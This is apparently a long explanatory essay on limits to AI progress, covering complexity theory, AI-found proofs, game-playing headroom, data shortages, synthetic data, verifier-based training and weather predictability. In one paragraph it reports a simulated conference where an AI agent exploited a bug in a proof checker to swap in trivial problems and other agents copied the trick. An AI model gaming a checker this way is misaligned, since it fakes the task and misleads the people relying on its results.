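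But approximation has limits too. In the wedding problem, tossing a coin for each guest satisfies seven eighths of the rules on average, since only one of the eight ways to place three guests breaks a given rule. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that if P and NP are different, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better fraction in every case, even when some arrangement satisfies every rule. Complexity is also a serious obstacle for tasks where a near miss has no value, such as finding an encryption key, because a key that is 99% correct doesn't decrypt the message.

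### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even assumptions about which problems are hard can be wrong. Since about 2000, many results in computer science have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind refer to "candidate refutations" of this hypothesis by AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

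The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, with a computer-checked proof. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 without human input, in 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels. OpenAI announced a similar result ten days later. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider checked the formal statement that OpenAI had verified and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's.

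Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's method becomes faster than trying every possibility only for problems with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so the discovery saves no time on any real one. But it removes the support for every proof that a problem is hard that assumed the hypothesis. Arguments that AI must stall because some task is too complex are weaker if they rest on this kind of assumption instead of a theorem.

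AI has also helped to prove new limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP are different. He also reports OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and according to the proof Aaronson reports, no method can do fundamentally better than n^2.25.

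Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which we know how much an algorithm could improve. For matrices with a million rows, the school method takes about 10^18 multiplications and the theoretical minimum is about 10^13.5, ignoring constant factors. This matters for AI because neural networks spend most of their computation on matrix multiplication. The practical gain may be much smaller, because most of the methods that improved on Strassen's exponent had such large overheads that nobody used them.

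### AI mathematics in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and it implies that a standard formula for counting primes is extremely accurate. The formula's count of the primes below 10^100 is now certain to be correct to about 46 digits. The axioms had always implied this, but nobody had proved it.

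Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Kai Williams writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves this exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept every step. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Those proofs assume set theory, as Gödel's work would lead one to expect.

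People were certain that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct well before they understood it. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the proof for human readers in 265 pages but still leaves thirteen steps unproved. Much of the original proof's length was unnecessary. Five days after it was posted, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein checked this version too. Both versions carry the same information in Shannon's sense, but people have a much better chance of learning from the shorter one.

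Alpöge spent months giving the AI expert guidance on the proof, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited in Leo Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that AI has settled a question about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, and that long-standing problems are "dropping like flies".

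Another result from November reached a limit on speed. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, like the roads between the 100 towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that always finds one in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. No method can do fundamentally better, because any method has to check every link at least once. The practical gain is small, because a method from 2000 was slower only by a factor that grows with the network but stays below five for any network that could exist.

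Computers have also checked past human reasoning. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, but most were minor and the theorem stands.

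All these results came without new measurements. The premises of the Riemann hypothesis were available for 167 years, so a lack of ideas and of the capacity to work them out held mathematicians back. This is strong evidence that human reasoning had a lot of room for improvement, at least in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how much room remains. Nobody knows how many open problems have proofs short enough to find, and a list of successes leaves out failed attempts.

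### Measuring headroom in games

Games let us compare players with perfect play. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions, and a careful adult already plays it perfectly. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's group began working on it in 1989 and proved in 2007 that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof needed only about 10^14 calculations, because most positions cannot arise if one side plays well. People had already come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in history, lost fewer than ten games in 45 years.

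Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and nobody has solved it. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best chess programs are rated around 3650 on computer lists. A lead of about 770 points would mean odds of more than 80 to 1. The two scales are only loosely connected, because programs seldom play rated games against people, but the gap is certainly large. Specialized programs can beat grandmasters in fast games even when the program starts without one of its knights.

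The gap between engines and perfect play is harder to estimate, partly because draws keep rating differences small. Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play. A perfect player that beat an engine in one game out of ten and drew the rest would score 55%, a lead of only 35 rating points. If it won half the games and drew the others, it would still lead by only 191. In correspondence championships, where players can consult engines for days over each move, nearly all games now end in draws. So from the usual starting position, the best engines are probably within 200 points of perfection, and perhaps much closer. But this estimate is inferred from drawn games, and a perfect player might set problems that no existing opponent can.

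Extra computation helps chess engines less and less. Andreas Strangmüller had the engine Komodo play against copies of itself that had twice as much time. The first doubling added about 140 rating points and the eighth about 50. Some of this decline may come from the growing number of draws, which make it harder for a better player to show its superiority.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw, on small boards where near-perfect opponents were available. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. This rate held almost until the programs reached perfect play, when the gains stopped. Making the board one cell wider and longer raised the computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

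In Go, which has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, the best humans turned out to be much further from the limit. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5185 in 2017, about 1,500 points above the top professionals, though ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate such gaps. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and still beat him.

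A Go program can play far better than any human on average and still make errors that a person can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a kind of encirclement that it misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program.

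### How AlphaZero learned from the rules alone

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, learned without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first the network's settings are random, so its output is worthless.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero looks ahead by running 800 short simulations. It mostly tries moves that the network rates highly, but also some that it has rarely tried, and it follows each line of play until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. Moves that lead to good positions get more simulations. This search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen without it.

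AlphaZero plays whole games against itself, using its network to look ahead before each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the choices made after looking ahead, and its predictions of the winner match the actual results. The improved network makes the next round of looking ahead more accurate, which produces better training examples. The earliest useful lessons come from finished games, where the rules determine the winner. The network then learns which earlier positions tend to lead to a win.

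In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialized chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. Training had turned a large amount of computation into judgement that AlphaZero could apply at once, so it needed to search only about a thousandth as many positions.

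Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as one of their main examples. The rules of chess and the training method are both short, so by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure the finished network contains almost no information beyond them. For an observer with limited computing power, the network contains a lot of information that would take a great deal of computation to work out again.

### How far closed domains generalize

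AlphaZero's method needs exact rules, a way to simulate the results of each action with little computation, and an automatic test of success. Mathematics in Lean comes close to meeting these requirements, since the computer accepts or rejects each proof. So does much of programming, because a program's code largely determines what it will do. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the already published code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them.

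Medicine is different because nobody knows all the rules. A system could practice treating a simulated disease millions of times, but wherever the simulation was wrong, the system would learn what works in the simulation instead of what works against the disease. Only measurements from real patients could reveal the mistake, however much the system practiced.

Poker shows the same limit in a game with fully known rules. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em. Their strategy is so close to perfect that an opponent could not show it to be beatable in a lifetime of play. It still loses many hands because the other player's cards are hidden.

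## What training experiments show about running short of data

Language models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or word fragments, about four for every three English words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. Someone reading eight hours a day would need more than 600,000 years to finish the Qwen3 text. People do not write new text fast enough to match this growth, so researchers have begun to study what happens when developers run short of text.

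### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first predicted that developers would use up the best text before 2026. They revised the paper in 2024, after other groups had found that models can learn as well from carefully filtered web pages as from books, and can benefit from training on the same text several times. The revised estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, which hold about 500 trillion tokens. Much of this text is duplicated or useless, so the group assumes that a fifth of the tokens are worth using, and that repetition makes each of those as useful as three. This gives a central estimate equivalent to 300 trillion tokens, though the true number could be about a third of that or three times as large.

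Villalobos and colleagues projected that, if training sets keep growing on trend, the largest will match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. It could happen slightly sooner if developers "overtrain" their models, which means giving a small model more text than would be most economical in training, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Qwen3's training set was about an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens, and if the largest sets grow 2.5-fold a year from there, they will reach that total in 2027. Part of Qwen3's set was already synthetic data, which is produced by a model or a simulation instead of by people or measurement. Most leading laboratories no longer publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit.

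Researchers at Epoch AI also roughly estimate that the whole web, including private pages, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens, images about 300 trillion and video about 1,350 trillion. The image and video figures depend heavily on how finely a model divides each picture. Some video, such as security footage, may also teach a model very little, even in large amounts. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind expect video to last longer than text, but they doubt that people alone can produce any of these kinds of data fast enough.

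The world contains far more information than people have written down. In a 2007 study, American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If that is typical, people speak more than 100 trillion words a day in total, and within three days they speak more than the estimated stock of usable text. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile records about 20 terabytes of images a night, so in about a week it collects as many bytes as Qwen3's training text. A DNA model called Evo 2 was trained in 2025 on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code.

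Text is still unusually valuable because its writers have already done much of the work of interpreting observations. A sentence that gives the distance to a star may summarize years of observation and argument, while most of the pixels in the observatory's images show empty sky. If text runs short, developers can still collect raw observations, but the model or someone else then has to draw the conclusions.

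### Reading the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 400 training runs, on models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). One model was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and an identical model on one pass through 178 billion tokens. The first model's prediction error was only 0.5% higher.

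Further repetition helped less and less. The group summarized its results in a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of times the model rereads it after the first pass, and R* is a constant, estimated from the experiments at about 15. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes to one pass over about 10.6 times as much. Even unlimited passes are equivalent to no more than about 16 times as much. Muennighoff's group could also replace up to half of the text with computer code without making the model worse at ordinary language tasks.

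These figures describe standard training methods, which developers designed when text was plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports what better methods can do when text is fixed and computation is unlimited. With standard methods, a large model that rereads a small set of text eventually overfits, meaning it memorizes its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. Weight decay counters this by pulling the model's parameters towards zero, so that the model keeps only patterns that recur across examples. The best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further, because each one makes different mistakes.

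With 200 million tokens, the combined methods approach a limit that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The researchers then trained a model an eighth of the group's size to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. But 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of Qwen3's training set. The researchers use their curves to predict a similar gain with more text, but nobody has published a test near full scale.

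Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues later studied diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass through the text hides different words and so provides new exercises, and these models kept improving for about 100 passes. In early 2026 the company Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in sample efficiency on 100 million tokens, using a group of large models. All of these methods extract more of the information already in the text without adding any, and the size of the gains suggests that standard training leaves much of it unused.

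People can learn language from much less data than today's models use. Language acquisition researchers estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Qwen3's training set contains about 270,000 times as many. The essay *But won't we run out of data* takes this as proof that a shortage can delay AI only until someone invents more efficient methods. The comparison does make it unlikely that sample efficiency is permanently stuck at today's level. But it doesn't show when better methods will arrive and, like the comparison between teenage drivers and Waymo's cars, it leaves out evolution and the senses. A 13-year-old also doesn't know the medicine, law and chemistry that a language model picks up from its trillions of tokens. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples to master a skill, but it would still need a source for each fact it couldn't predict.

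### Learning from text that models wrote

Models can produce almost unlimited text, but training on it can make later models much worse. Suppose each generation of a model writes 1,000 sentences and the next generation learns only from those. If a fact appears once in 1,000 sentences on average, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, and then no later generation can learn it. Over many generations, the models learn fewer and fewer facts, and rare facts tend to disappear before common ones.

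Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models can deteriorate when each is trained on the previous one's output, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in every generation, the models deteriorated much less.

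Developers would be unlikely to throw away all their human text, so Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. Small language models trained on simple stories got worse with each generation when new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but not when the synthetic stories were added to the originals. The group saw the same pattern in models that generate molecules and pictures of faces.

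They explain the difference mathematically for a simple case, in which the model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let e be the error of the first model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds another e, so the error after n generations is n × e, or 100e after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, the newest synthetic batch makes up only 1/n of the total and adds an error of e/n². The total error is then e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds e × π²/6, or about 1.64e.

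Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't make synthetic text as good as human text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved in 2024, again for a simplified model, that even if only 1% of a training set is flawed synthetic data, adding more data can eventually stop helping. The two results are compatible, since an error can stay below a fixed limit without ever falling to zero. Accumulation also requires more computation with each generation. When Joshua Kazdan and colleagues kept the amount of training constant by using a fixed-size sample of the growing collection, their models deteriorated more than with full accumulation, but less than when new data replaced the old.

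Synthetic text works better when it stays close to a human original. For its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared ways of teaching facts from encyclopedia-style text. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for a model trained once on each of ten different rewordings. The rewordings added no facts, but a model trained on several wordings of a fact is less likely to memorize one particular sentence.

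Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third reworded text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on reworded text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was noticeably worse. Rewording can therefore make a limited supply of human text go further, but there is no sign that it can replace human text.

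### How computation becomes training data

A model can also produce training data that are better than its usual output, provided that something can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem on only 5% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. A program compares each answer with the known solution, and a developer trains the model on the successful attempts. The model may now solve this problem half the time and solve similar but harder problems, which it almost never solved before, on 5% of its attempts. The developer then repeats the process with the harder problems. AlphaZero improved at board games in much the same way, using a look-ahead search instead of repeated attempts.

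In 2023 Avi Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this procedure to mathematics and programming, and their models learned more from their own checked solutions than from human-written ones. But the gains soon ran out. On the programming problems, almost all the improvement came in the first round, and further rounds led the model to overfit its small set of problems.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model more directly, by making actions that earn a reward more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in early 2025 to train R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems that a program could grade. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem. Training then made the steps in solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, and those in the other solutions less likely. This stage used no worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school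 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to write longer arguments and go back over its steps.

Each verdict provides little information. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, learning whether it succeeded provides 0.29 bits on average. If the chance is one in a million, the average falls to 0.00002 bits, because the verdict is almost certainly "wrong". Developers therefore look for problems that the model can solve some of the time. Even at one bit per verdict, a million verdicts come to 125 kilobytes, or about a billionth of the size of Qwen3's training text.

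When training supplies so little information, some of the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Yiping Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that training on a single mathematics problem raised a small Qwen model's score on a standard test from 36% to 73.6%. Rulin Shao and colleagues gave another Qwen model random rewards, which carry no information about the answers, and its score still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Apparently the Qwen models had learned useful methods from their original training text, and almost any further training made them use those methods more often.

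Researchers at Tsinghua University tested whether reinforcement learning adds any new ability. Models trained with it did better when they had one attempt at each problem, but when every model had hundreds of attempts, the models without this training solved more problems. The training seemed to make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. Nvidia researchers then trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some that the original model failed on every attempt. The 2026 results in mathematics also count against the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more frequent, since no human text contained those proofs. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training, which often use synthetic tasks of this kind, have begun to overtake the original training on text as the largest use of computation.

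### Where new information enters

A proof checker's verdict adds no information in Shannon's sense, but a model that could not have predicted the verdict can still learn from it. This lets developers keep turning computation into usable knowledge in mathematics for as long as the model finds problems of the right difficulty.

A simulator supplies whatever its programmers know about the world. Genewein and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a large collection of simulated tasks generated by a program. Developers can produce more of this experience by adding computers. But, as with the simulated disease, training in the simulator cannot reveal where the programmers were wrong.

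Only contact with the world outside the computer brings in facts that nobody knew. A robot can learn about a cup by dropping it, and a model that suggests a car repair can learn from the owner whether the engine started. Genewein and colleagues think conversations with millions or billions of users, combined with extra computation spent improving the answers, could become a major source of data just beyond a model's present ability. How fast this source grows depends on how many users there are and how quickly they respond. Laboratory experiments may take much longer.

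The model also learns any mistakes in the checker. The DeepMind group describes a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some reported the cheating and organized a boycott. If a developer had used the checker's verdicts for training, the next model would have learned to exploit the bug instead of learning mathematics. Essays, business plans and scientific ideas have no exact checker, so developers have to rely on human opinion or on another model, and the model being trained also learns that judge's tastes and errors.

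These methods suggest that the shortage of human text makes progress harder but may not stop it. Genewein and colleagues similarly call it a possible friction but not a fundamental blocker if computation can produce data quickly enough. The case is strongest for mathematics and programming.

### The abstraction barrier

Even unlimited text might not be enough if learning from text has its own limits. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, a member of the group, that they call the abstraction barrier. Under this hypothesis, language models can recombine human concepts very quickly and with excellent memory but cannot form fundamentally new ones. People formed concepts such as force and energy by observing the world, acting on it and discarding ideas that failed, whereas language models receive these concepts ready-made.

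The group illustrates this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as many tokens as today, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. The researchers think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, an AI would have to develop new concepts from raw observations and test them in the world, so its progress might be no faster than that of experimental science. The group adds that many such AIs working together could still far surpass people.

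A model could fail the test in this thought experiment because it has poor concepts or because it has too few facts. In 1650 nobody had measured the speed of light or noticed the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, so even an ideal reasoner would have lacked much of the evidence for relativity. Human scientists needed more than two centuries of further work to reach the theory.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. He suggested this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*. By 1911, most of the ideas and measurements the theory needed had been published. Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.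 Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein took another four years to combine them.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of DeepMind argues that today's language models could not have arrived at Einstein's theory because they have no mechanism for abduction, which is proposing a new explanation. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he could not deduce his axioms because they were the premises of the theory, so Zahavy concludes that he needed abduction. He thinks models with a physically consistent picture of the world might provide the missing mechanism.

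The argument about evidence is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A system could propose many sets of axioms, deduce what each one predicts, and reject those that conflict with the few available measurements. Einstein's work looked partly like this. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of the theory accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions. The final version in 1915 gave the full 43. Zahavy's three categories do not settle whether a language model can propose good enough candidates, which is a practical question.

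Experiments have had mixed results. 张 describes work by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who trained an AI model on many imaginary planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system instead of finding the single law of gravity. It failed to abstract, although the experiment tested only one way of training. In contrast, AlexNot, a system that searches for programs, recovered known physical equations from sparse measurements because it explicitly looked for short rules.

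Mullainathan is more optimistic about mathematics. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called this genuine conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. The AI still drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. This result is hard to reconcile with an absolute barrier to new concepts, but it doesn't show that a model can find new concepts in physical observations, where no proof checker can confirm that it is making progress.

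### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have begun to train models on historical text alone, because later knowledge still influences a modern model's answers when it is told to ignore everything after 1911 (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). One of the largest of these "vintage" models is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a model about half the size of talkie on 54 billion tokens (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a 3.1-billion-word collection of Polish from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

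Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt at rediscovery by training a model on text from before 1900. 张 reports that Hla gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One answer suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most answers failed, and they usually imitated the language of old physics books without showing how the phenomena were connected.

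Hla's prompts also helped the model a good deal. The lift thought experiment dates from 1907 and was one of Einstein's most important steps towards general relativity. Even by choosing the photoelectric effect, Hla showed the model which of the many puzzles of 1900 deserved attention. A later version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, went through reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. If the grader in such training draws on modern physics, its rewards can lead the model towards answers no one in 1900 could have given.

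Levine's group also tested generalization by showing vintage models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asking them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each task. The models did far worse than modern ones, and all their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. Changing one character is still far simpler than devising a new theory of gravity, though larger vintage models did slightly better on the programming tasks.

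Later knowledge also leaks into these models because libraries misdate some documents and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into Talkie, and an earlier version could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Researchers look for leaks by testing how well a model predicts descriptions of dated events. Luo and colleagues assembled 2,344 events for such tests. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, recommends a comparison with a control model, since some events are harder to predict than others regardless of the training text. Talkie's predictions get worse for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s may partly explain why the change is less clear in those decades.

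Conversation training can also leak modern influences into a model. Levine's group used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of the modern web.

In *The Einstein Test* (2026), David Benrimoh, David Harel and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, then give the system a collection of everything known before the breakthrough and nothing from afterwards. Developers who don't know the target can't tailor their prompts or rewards to it. A success would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, provided no later knowledge had leaked into the collection.

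Failures are harder to interpret, because today's vintage models are weak in other ways. To separate the effects of old text from those of small size, Levine's group trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the modern web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as text that people had copied by hand, and simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Nobody would expect even the twin to invent a theory as deep as relativity, so talkie's inability to do so is weak evidence about the effect of its cut-off.

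A decisive test would need a model as capable as the best current ones but without their modern knowledge, and the shortage of old text makes such a model hard to train. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Qwen3's developers trained it on about 36 trillion. Repeating and rewording the old text could make up part of the difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems could add reasoning skill without adding facts about the twentieth century, as long as the problems came from methods known in 1911.

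## Where missing information limits prediction and laboratory science

No book or web page records the exact state of the atmosphere this morning. Forecasters have to measure it, and every measurement contains some error. In a chaotic system these errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Let δ₀ be the initial error, Δ the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, and λ the rate at which errors grow. The forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast stays useful, is:

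T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, so they grow at a rate of λ = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 per day. Instruments that are a thousand times more accurate add ln(1,000)/λ ≈ 20 days to the forecast. To add another 20 days, they would have to be a million times more accurate than the original ones. Each extra bit of precision extends the forecast by one doubling time, here two days. A better reasoner could correct mistakes in the forecasting model, but by the data processing inequality it could not recover precision that the observations do not contain.

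### Why better measurements may stop helping

The formula applies only to very small errors. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues explain in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) that in a turbulent fluid, both δ₀ and Δ must be smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. For a wind of 10 metres per second and air movements about a kilometre across, their equations give eddies as small as a fifth of a millimetre. Errors at that scale nearly triple every three thousandths of a second. Forecasters will never measure the whole atmosphere that finely, so their errors will always be too large for the formula to describe exactly.

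The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids can be forecast only up to a fixed time ahead, however small the initial error. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his reasoning. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days, but errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds double faster still. The small-scale errors then spread to larger scales.

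Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and forecasts storms seven days ahead. A bigger computer allows boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original horizon. The halving is an assumption made to simplify the arithmetic, and Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, impose such a limit. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof from OpenAI that solutions of these equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. That proof addresses a related question, but it does not establish how fast errors grow in ordinary weather.

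Estimates of how far ahead the weather can be predicted vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates from more detailed models are about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

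### How far ahead AI can forecast the weather

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather, and by many measures they now beat the best physics-based models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed forecasters would search for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn how weather patterns develop, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. The estimate therefore applied to one method and was little guide to what a better learner could do with the same records.

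In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested how errors in weather forecasts grow when the initial error is reduced a thousandfold. In a physics-based model, the tiny errors grew very quickly at first, as Lorenz expected, but in Pangu-Weather, an AI model, they grew at the same slow rate as large ones. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better instruments would keep extending how far ahead we can forecast.

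Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They experimented on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them well, and their small errors grew slowly. Networks of the same design trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Apparently a network can learn the average effect of the fast motions without tracking them.

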